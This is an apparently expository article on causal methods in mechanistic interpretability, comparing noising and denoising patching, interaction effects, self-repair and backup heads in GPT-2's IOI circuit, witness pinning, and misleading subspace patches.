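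Hall (2004) argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" has two meanings. One is dependence, which is not transitive. The other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another, and which is transitive. But many claims about circuits cannot be claims about production. The name movers arguably produce "Mary" by copying it, while the S-inhibition heads only keep "John" from drawing attention away from "Mary". Hall calls this double prevention and treats it as dependence without production. The duplicate-token heads act through the S-inhibition heads, so researchers who call them causes of "Mary" have to mean that "Mary" depends on them, and dependence is not transitive.

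### Testing the links and the path together

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, propose a stricter test, under which A affects Y if A affects M, M affects Y, and the whole path from A through M to Y has an effect. They searched GPT-2 small for paths that carry skills such as induction. After they removed the 466 paths they found for induction, the model gave its original answer in none of their test samples, compared with 29% after they removed 500 random paths.

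This shows that the paths matter as a group. It doesn't test the proposed rule on any single path, because the search removed connections one at a time and then identified paths from the connections that remained. The rule also fails in the cancelling network if "A affects Y" means that changing A changes the output. If a change in A reaches only M, Y becomes 0, so the path and both its links have an effect. But setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1.

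The rule is correct about the effect along one route, but not about the net effect. Hitchcock draws the same distinction for causation in general. When people say that a cause has an effect, they can mean its effect along a particular route, with the other routes held as they were, or its net effect along all routes. In the cancelling network, A has an effect along each route but no net effect.

Claims about upstream components therefore need different experiments, depending on which meaning of "cause" they use.

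| Claim | Meaning of "cause" | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling head 3.0 would change the answer | Net dependence | Change 3.0, let everything recompute, measure the answer |
| Head 3.0 affects the answer through the S-inhibition heads | Effect along a route | Let the change in 3.0 reach only those heads, measure the answer |
| Head 3.0 helps determine what the S-inhibition heads write | Local dependence | Change 3.0, measure their output |
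| Head 3.0 is part of the history of this answer | Transitive causation | Test each link separately |

To predict what will happen after editing only A, a developer needs to know Y's net dependence on A. That dependence can change when someone edits another part of the network. In the cancelling network, for example, A has no net effect on Y, but if a developer fixes M at 1, setting A to 0 raises Y from 1 to 2.

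## What a patching score measures

A patching score depends on both the patched component and what the rest of the network is computing, so the same attention head can look essential in one experiment and useless in another. Researchers usually read the score as a property of the component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) separates the component's influence from that of the rest of the network by comparing four runs of the network.

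### Noising, denoising and interaction

In a patching experiment on a component M, the researcher chooses which prompt the network processes and which prompt M's output comes from. With one clean and one corrupted prompt, there are four combinations. In the table, Y is the logit difference. The first digit stands for the prompt the network processes and the second for the prompt M's output comes from (1 for clean, 0 for corrupted).

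| Run | Prompt | M's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y₁₁ |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | Y₁₀ |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | Y₀₁ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y₀₀ |

The noising effect, or natural indirect effect (NIE), is how much the output falls when M alone takes its corrupted value. The denoising effect, or pure indirect effect (PIE), is how much the output rises when M alone takes its clean value:

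NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

Both effects compare the same two values of M. They differ only in the prompt that the rest of the network processes, so any gap between them shows that M's effect depends on the rest of the network. This gap is the interaction (INT):

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Adding PIE to INT cancels Y₀₁ and Y₀₀ and leaves Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, so NIE = PIE + INT. A researcher who has only the noising effect cannot tell how much of it is interaction, because computing INT also requires the denoised and corrupted runs.

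The interaction is a joint effect of M and the rest of the network. The total effect of changing the prompt, Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, is the sum of PIE, INT and the effect of changing everything except M (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀). The noising score for M includes the whole interaction, while the denoising score includes none of it.

The name "natural indirect effect" is confusing because it has been used for two different effects. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined it with the input held at its reference value, which makes it the denoising effect if the corrupted prompt is the reference. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele used the same name for the noising effect. The two definitions give different values for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and who recovers only with both. The patient doesn't recover if given aspirin without the drug, so the indirect effect is 0 by Pearl's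 definition. Taking the aspirin away during treatment prevents recovery, so the effect is 1 by VanderWeele's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is the more common experiment on language models.

### AND and OR gates

Suppose M and another component, B, both copy an input that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The scores for M then depend on how the output combines M with B.

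| Output | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (M + B) / 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

M does the same thing in all three networks. Noising and denoising scores differ for the two gates in the same way that path patching and blocking scores do. When the contributions are additive, the two scores match.

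Heimersheim and Nanda use these gates to advise researchers which experiment to run. Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, and denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can occur in transformers where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads are redundant. Since researchers rarely know beforehand which structure is present, they should run both experiments.

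Heimersheim and Nanda also show what this means for upstream components, using a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising single components identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't help, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is missing from the corrupted prompt. Restoring the neuron works because its stored output comes from a run in which everything upstream was clean. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore credit only the downstream neuron, although it could not have produced that output without the upstream head.

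### The recanting witness

An effect through a mediator M is hard to isolate when a variable lies both on the route under study and on a route that bypasses M. Mediation researchers call such a variable a recanting witness. In *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) give the example of a training programme for unemployed people that raises participants' confidence. Confidence is the recanting witness because it reduces depression both directly and by helping participants find work.

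No trial can isolate the effect of training on depression through finding work, because a participant's confidence would need two values at once. It would have to affect the job search as if the participant had been trained, and affect depression directly as if they had not.

For every attention head and MLP in a transformer, the residual stream just before it is a recanting witness, because the component reads the stream and the skip connection also carries it past the component to later layers. For an attention head, the other heads in its layer provide further routes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call all the routes around a component its bypass.

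Denoising performs an experiment on a network that is impossible with people. It gives M the output it would produce from the clean stream, while the skip connection still carries the corrupted stream. The score therefore measures the effect along the routes through M with the bypass held at its corrupted value. Because the skip connection always provides a bypass, the experimenter has to choose whether to hold it at its clean or corrupted value. This choice affects the score only if later layers combine M's output with the bypass non-additively.

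### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction that depends on three quantities:

|INT| ≤ (distance M moves) × (distance the bypass moves) × (maximum curvature)

The distances measure how far the outputs of M and its bypass move between the two prompts. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the logit difference changes as the residual stream changes. The maximum is over the region between the four runs. If the rest of the network is linear in that region, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however far M's output moves.

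Suppose Y = M × B, the simplest curved function, and both components are 1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. The four combinations of clean and corrupted values give outputs of 9, 3, 3 and 1, so NIE is 6, PIE is 2 and INT is 4. If the clean prompt is more similar to the corrupted one and both components are 2 on it, the outputs are 4, 2, 2 and 1, so NIE is 2, PIE is 1 and INT is 1. Halving the difference in each component between the two prompts reduces INT to a quarter of its earlier value.

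Transformers contain many such products. For example, an attention head multiplies the values it reads by its attention weights. If an upstream component affects a later head's attention weights and the bypass supplies the values, their effects on the head's output will interact.

The limit depends on the prompts as well as the network, so a different corrupted prompt can change how important a component appears. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both scores for every attention head on several tasks and compared the two rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when their order is identical.

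| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. Agreement prompts, for example, differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

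Symmetry may also explain part of the agreement. In the first two rows, either prompt in a pair could serve as the clean one. Swapping which prompt is clean, and with it which answer is right, turns the noising effect into the denoising effect. If a test set contains equally many pairs in each direction, each head's average noising effect must equal its average denoising effect, even if the interaction is large on individual pairs.

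The interaction also depends on how the components are connected. To test circuit-finding methods against a known circuit, researchers often use Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. Of 129 compiled programs, 99 had no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that ranks components by noising alone can therefore do well on these programs and still give misleading rankings in GPT-2.

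### Scores for the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the scores of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' original study. The table shows eight of the heads, from latest to earliest.

| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
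| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Head 9.9 ranks first in the model when heads are scored by denoising, because restoring it alone raises the logit difference by 2.575. It ranks 12th when they are scored by noising, because corrupting it while the rest of the network is clean lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Head 9.6 falls from 2nd place to 142nd out of 144, and corrupting it slightly improves the model's performance. One likely reason for these drops is that backup heads take over from the corrupted name movers.

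The upstream heads show the opposite pattern. Head 3.0 has a noising effect of 0.544 and no measurable denoising effect, so its whole noising effect is interaction. All nine of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by denoising effect, at 19th.

The choice of prompts makes this result almost inevitable. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in a corrupted prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol. Restoring an upstream head may redirect the name movers' attention, but they can still copy only one of those three names, which barely changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A name mover's restored output, by contrast, already encodes "Mary". The corrupted prompt also has no repeated name, so when one upstream head is restored, the others still have no repetition to detect.

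Denoising can detect heads that steer attention when both names are in the corrupted prompt. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with such prompts, restoring the S-inhibition heads was enough for a full recovery. A denoising score near zero for an upstream head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no role, unless the corrupted run has everything else the head needs to affect the answer.

Noising can also miss upstream heads when the prompts are similar. With swapped names, the two scores nearly agree, but noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. A likely reason is that exchanging every "Mary" and "John" leaves the repeated name in the same positions. The induction heads mainly pass on position, so their outputs would hardly differ between the prompts. A small interaction makes a score easier to interpret,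 but it doesn't show that the prompts differed in the relevant information.

The denoising effect also varied a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average, so a head's average score is a poor guide to what it did on a particular prompt.

### Reading the interaction

Removing the interaction and ranking components by PIE alone would discard most of the upstream half of the circuit in the IOI task. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that medical researchers should treat interaction as informative, although statisticians often regard it as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same position on neural networks. In the IOI circuit, a positive interaction with a PIE near zero marks heads that matter only when other heads are working, and a negative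 interaction mostly marks heads that contribute less when the rest of the circuit is intact.

The sign is easy to interpret in this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. INT measures how a head interacts with its whole bypass, so researchers have to patch components together to identify which other component is responsible. The cross-interaction of two heads is the effect of noising both minus the sum of the effects of noising each separately.

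Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads upstream of them in the main chain. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, so each head matters less once the other is corrupted. The largest was between heads 5.5 and 8.6:

joint effect = 1.082 + 1.214 − 0.503 = 1.793

If head 5.5 acted only through head 8.6, corrupting both would have the same effect as corrupting 8.6 alone, which is 1.214. The joint effect is 0.579 larger, so just over half of head 5.5's effect remains when 8.6 is corrupted. Other S-inhibition heads could carry this remaining effect.

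Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret the negative values as serial dependence, in which the S-inhibition heads rely on the upstream heads. This fits the path-patching results, but a negative cross-interaction alone would not establish serial dependence. In the toy networks, the cross-interaction is −1 both when M copies A and the output copies M, and when A and M copy the input separately and the output needs both. Researchers still need blocking to tell these two cases apart.

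A positive cross-interaction suggests that two components can partly replace each other. In the greater-than task, earlier researchers had described the first few MLPs of GPT-2 small mostly as a chain. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. A pure chain would give a negative cross-interaction, so the two MLPs must also overlap in what they do. Scoring them one at a time therefore understates the importance of this upstream pair.

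### Patching measures a contrast and ablation measures a level

Patching and zero ablation can disagree about a component even when components don't interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* explains why for networks in which the components' contributions add up to a score whose sign decides the answer. Patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while zero ablation removes its whole contribution on one input.

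A component can have a large effect when ablated and none when patched. For example, a component that contributes 5 to the score on both inputs has a contrast of 0, so patching it does nothing, but ablating it changes the score by 5. The reverse can also happen, even in a network with two components. Suppose the score is a₁ + a₂, and the network answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative.

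| Run | a₁ | a₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Second input | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| First input, a₁ patched from the second | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| First input, a₁ ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The components are interchangeable, so patching either one flips the answer, but ablating either one does not. A researcher who only patched would conclude that each component controls the answer, and one who only ablated would conclude that neither matters.

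This example also shows that interaction depends on the metric. There is no interaction in the score, because patching a₁ moves it by 1.5 in either direction. But the network is an OR gate when the metric is its "yes" or "no" answer. If the second input is the clean one, corrupting one component leaves the answer at "yes", and restoring one component in the corrupted run changes "no" to "yes". NIE is therefore 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1. The threshold between "yes" and "no" creates the interaction, which is a reason to measure patches with a continuous quantity such as the logit difference.

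The same paper reports a case in a small trained transformer that had to look up a value from a list of pairs. A marker indicated whether to use the displayed key as it stood or unscramble it first. A search found one site, the output of the first-layer MLP, where a patch could switch the model between these two ways of reading the key. Patching it flipped the answer 85% of the time, with a median recovery of 1.043, slightly more than the full difference between the two inputs. When the weights that feed this site were ablated, the model still answered 57% of the affected prompts correctly.

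Real networks satisfy the additive assumption only approximately. Across 39 ablations in five trained networks, the additive model predicted the answers less well as the interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that appeared to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.

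## Later components that hide an upstream cause

Removing a component that matters in the intact network can have almost no effect, because later components make up for the loss. Philosophers have long studied this pattern through the example of two people throwing rocks at a bottle, which Mueller applies to neural networks.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle, and either rock alone could shatter it. If both rocks hit at once, the shattering has two sufficient causes, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through where the bottle stood, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so an experimenter who removes one throw at a time concludes that Suzy's made no difference. That conclusion is plainly wrong in the preemption case, because Suzy's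 rock broke the bottle.

An experimenter can distinguish preemption from overdetermination by removing Suzy's throw and holding Billy's rock to what it actually did. Under preemption, Billy's rock hit nothing, so the bottle survives. Under overdetermination, his rock also hit the bottle, so the bottle still breaks unless the experimenter removes his throw too.

In the IOI circuit, the name movers correspond to Suzy and the backup heads to Billy. Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating all three name movers and remeasuring each head's direct effect on the logits. They listed eight heads whose effect then exceeded a 2% threshold. Only four of these behave like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

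Mueller writes that single ablations would find the primary component and miss its backup. That is true only if the backup repairs only part of the damage. If it repaired everything, single ablations would miss both. Overdetermination is harder to uncover, because there is no known component from which to start searching for the others. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, and suspected that the effects of redundant components usually add together, so that ablating any one of them has a measurable effect.

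### Compensating layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues gave this kind of compensation its popular name. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at the last token by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They compared every layer's direct effect (the effect that doesn't pass through later components) on the logit of the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

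For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the top answer by less than the layer's direct effect, even though the ablation also removed that layer's output from the input to later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the direct effect also predicted the response well, explaining 92% of its variance at layer 23 of 32.

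Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

*The Hydra Effect* includes a toy model that helps in interpreting a null result. Let x normally equal the input u, and let the output be x plus whatever a later component adds. In erasure, the later component always adds −x, so the output is 0 whatever x is. In self-repair, it adds nothing while x = u but adds u when x is set to 0, so the output is u either way. Setting x to 0 therefore doesn't change the output in either case, even though x had supplied all of the output under self-repair and none of it under erasure.

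### Self-repair after removing a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They measure

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, something has made up the other 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports resample ablations of heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on up to a million tokens of text. It focuses on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

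Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed almost none, while on others the repair exceeded the loss from removing the head, so the model did better without it.

Part of the repair needed no later head or MLP at all, because the final normalisation step magnifies what is left when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. If S and S′ are the stream's sizes before and after the ablation, then

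change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling offset 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

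Some of the repair also came from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head subtracts 0.7x, removing the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for most of this effect on a given token, but they differed from one token to the next. For one head, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of tokens.

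Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models had learned to repair themselves. After finding that normalisation contributes to repair, they warned that much of it might be a side effect of putting a network into states that no input produces. They also think that the damage to circuit research is limited, because a few components matter far more than the rest and researchers can usually still detect an important one even if its measured effect shrinks considerably. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components.

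### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like a useless component. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect of zero. No score that uses only these measurements of the intact network can then tell them apart. Their remedy is to ablate every candidate twice, once with the primary components in place and once without them:

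score = size of the candidate's effect with the primaries removed − size of its effect with them present

The size is how far the ablation shifts the model's probabilities over all tokens, so researchers don't need to know the right answer.

Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small cut an average logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads and checked the ranking against the eight documented backup heads. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (guessing would give 0.5). Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model and 0.767 for the best ranking computed only after the removal.

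The result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much the model is damaged. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task, and how far their removal shifted the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40. Normalisation does not explain the result either, since freezing it raised the AUC to 0.983.

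Still, some of the success came from how the backups were labeled. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by their effect after removing the same three name movers, so the labels and the method rely on nearly the same experiment. In a more independent test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so those heads could not compensate.

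| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The eight documented backups | 0.57 |
| The top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 (± 0.37) |

The response of these heads therefore helps preserve the answer, but something else also contributes, because freezing the documented backups still leaves a logit difference of about 1.7.

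The method performs less well outside this circuit. In 12 tests on four kinds of head, the scores agreed in direction with measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Pinning later components

Conditional co-ablation starts from primaries that somebody has already identified. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, instead copy the experiment in which Billy's rock must do what it actually did. They borrow the term "witness" from Halpern's theory of actual causation for a later component that the experimenter pins to its value in the starting run. With M as the component under test and W as the witnesses, the noising effect becomes

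output of the clean run − output with M corrupted and W held at its clean values

The witnesses are pinned, so they cannot change in response to the loss of M. Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so the method averages over many randomly drawn sets of witnesses and patched components.

| Group in the IOI circuit | Ordinary noising effect | Effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
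| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

By the ordinary score, the backups look about five times as important as the heads they back up. Pinning reverses the order.

When *Slaying the Hydra* used pinning to search for circuits, pinning every eligible head made the circuits worse on all three quality measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved one measure and worsened two. The paper has no full explanation, but one likely reason is that pinning later heads blocks the effects of upstream ones. Head 3.0, for example, can affect the answer only through later heads, so pinning all of them would reduce its measured effect to zero. Pinning recovers the name movers because they act directly on the logits, but the same procedure would hide most of the upstream circuit.

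### Recruited, or acting all along?

Wang and colleagues described the backups as heads that do not normally move the name but start doing so when the name movers are ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes instead that the compensating components already respond to the upstream signal in the clean run, usually by opposing it, and that ablation removes this opposition.

A single ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states. The study therefore varied the upstream signal by degrees. Four language models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the clean value, −1 is the value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later direction (a neuron or another small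 part of the weights) contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a line:

contribution = own part + slope × λ

The signal could reach 81 later directions, and 68 of them had a slope of contribution against signal that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of those 68, the slope was negative, so the contribution rose as the signal fell. For example, on true statements, the fitted contribution of one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B rose from −1.06 in the clean run to −0.33 at the halfway dose and +0.40 at full reversal. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the directions that the researchers checked.

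The lines also predicted the contributions at two doses left out of the fit, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But those doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted the contributions there better than a line did. The experiment therefore supports a smooth response but doesn't establish that the response is strictly linear.

In GPT-2 small, the same researchers varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. Earlier work had found that it suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, so it has less to suppress once the name movers stop promoting "Mary".

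Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues got a more mixed result in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They measured each head's noising effect with the name movers intact and again with all three ablated. The last column of the table is the sum of the intact effect and the published change, except for head 10.7, whose value they report directly.

| Head | Behaves like a name mover? | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated |
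|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | No | −1.249 | 0.27 |

Three of the four backups that behave like name movers contribute almost no more when the name movers are ablated. This is expected for head 9.0, which is not downstream of any name mover. Head 9.7 is not downstream of one either, so ablating the name movers cannot have recruited these two of the eight documented backups.

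The sum of the eight backups' contributions rises from 0.45 to 1.51. This is close to Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, although sums of separate effects are only a rough guide. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for more than 80% of the rise. Head 11.2 was working against the right answer in the intact model, so much of its change comes from no longer doing so. Head 10.2 was already helping slightly and then helped six times as much, which looks more like recruitment. The change in head 10.7 alone, about 1.5, is larger than the changes in all eight backups combined.

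Some of the disagreement is about words. Ablation doesn't change the network's weights, so in one sense every compensating response was there all along. A negative slope can mean that a head starts to help more or that it hinders less, so the head need not oppose the answer in the clean run. The factual question is how the response changes as the name movers are weakened by different amounts. If backups are recruited only when the name movers fail, a small weakening should do nothing, and a larger one should switch the backups on. If the response is always present, even a small weakening should produce a proportionate change.

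Deciding between these would take dose curves for single prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* fitted its lines to averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, which can hide abrupt changes. If a head switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt, and those doses were spread evenly over the range, its average response would be a straight line. The experiment should also use one kind of ablation throughout. Head 10.6 barely responded when the researchers swapped in values for the opposite name, but its effect grew by half when Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated the name movers with values from sentences about unrelated people.

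### What a null ablation shows about an upstream component

Suppose that removing an upstream component A leaves the output unchanged. If all downstream components could change in response, this shows that the output does not depend on A overall, for those prompts and that replacement value. A may still have affected later components. In each of the four networks below, X and A are 1 in the clean run, the output is 1, and removing A leaves it at 1. B is a later component.

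| Network | B | Output | B removed | A removed, B held at its clean value | A and B both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is idle | X | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overdetermination | X | A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption | X and not A | A or B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | −A | X + A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Freezing B reveals A's effect under preemption and erasure, but not under overdetermination, where B already produced the full effect by itself. Removing B alone distinguishes overdetermination from idleness, while removing both A and B distinguishes preemption from erasure. No single experiment in the table identifies all four networks, so a researcher with a null result needs to run several experiments before concluding that A plays no part.

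A backup can hide an upstream cause only if it gets its information by a route that avoids the upstream component. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and some of their backups seem to respond to the same upstream signal. When Rushing and Nanda copied the residual stream that the name movers read into the input of these backups, the backups began to move names. If a researcher corrupts that signal, the backups lose it too, which probably helps explain why the S-inhibition heads have larger noising effects than the name movers. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. Upstream causes may therefore be easier to detect than the late components they act through, at least where those components share a source.

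When a backup has its own source, freezing it works like the blocking experiment and shows whether A had an effect through other routes. To test head 3.0, a researcher would hold the backups at their clean values but leave the S-inhibition heads and name movers free, since those carry the effect. The choice of what to freeze is not always so clear, because freezing a head such as 10.7 would remove a real route to the answer along with the compensation.

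Another objection to the whole procedure is that removing A while freezing B puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary runs. No prompt produces a corrupted name mover together with backups that behave as if it were intact, and Rushing and Nanda warn that networks can behave erratically in such states. In the erasure network, freezing B makes A look decisive, although B completely cancels A's contribution in every ordinary run.

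The objection also applies to ordinary ablation, since there may be no prompt that produces the state with A removed and B free. In pinning's favour, B may take only the value it had in the clean run, just as Billy's rock really did miss. Only the combination of that value with a replaced A is artificial, so the result is more credible if it holds across several different replacement values for A.

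Whether to study the frozen network depends on the claim. A null result in the unfrozen network correctly predicts what editing head 3.0 would do, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that head 3.0 helped produce "Mary" in a run where nothing triggered the backups.

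## Interventions that produce an effect the network does not normally produce

A positive patching result can suggest an upstream cause that doesn't exist, just as a null result can hide a real one. The patch may change the answer by a route that no earlier component normally uses. A researcher who mistakes the patched part for a mediator will then add a connection to the circuit diagram that plays no role in ordinary runs. The risk is greatest with methods that search for the part to patch, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), because they select whatever changes the output in the desired way.

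### Opening an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden units. Given a number x, the network computes

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries that signal. The first unit is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

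Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along the sum of h₁ and h₂ sets h₁ + h₂ to its source value, 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at its base value, 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The dormant unit, h₂, is now active, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching h₃ would give.

| Part patched | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
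| Only the sum of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the difference h₁ − h₂ | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Fully replacing both units does not change the output. Patching the sum alone adds 4 to the output, and patching the difference alone subtracts 4. In ordinary runs, the sum and the difference always change together.

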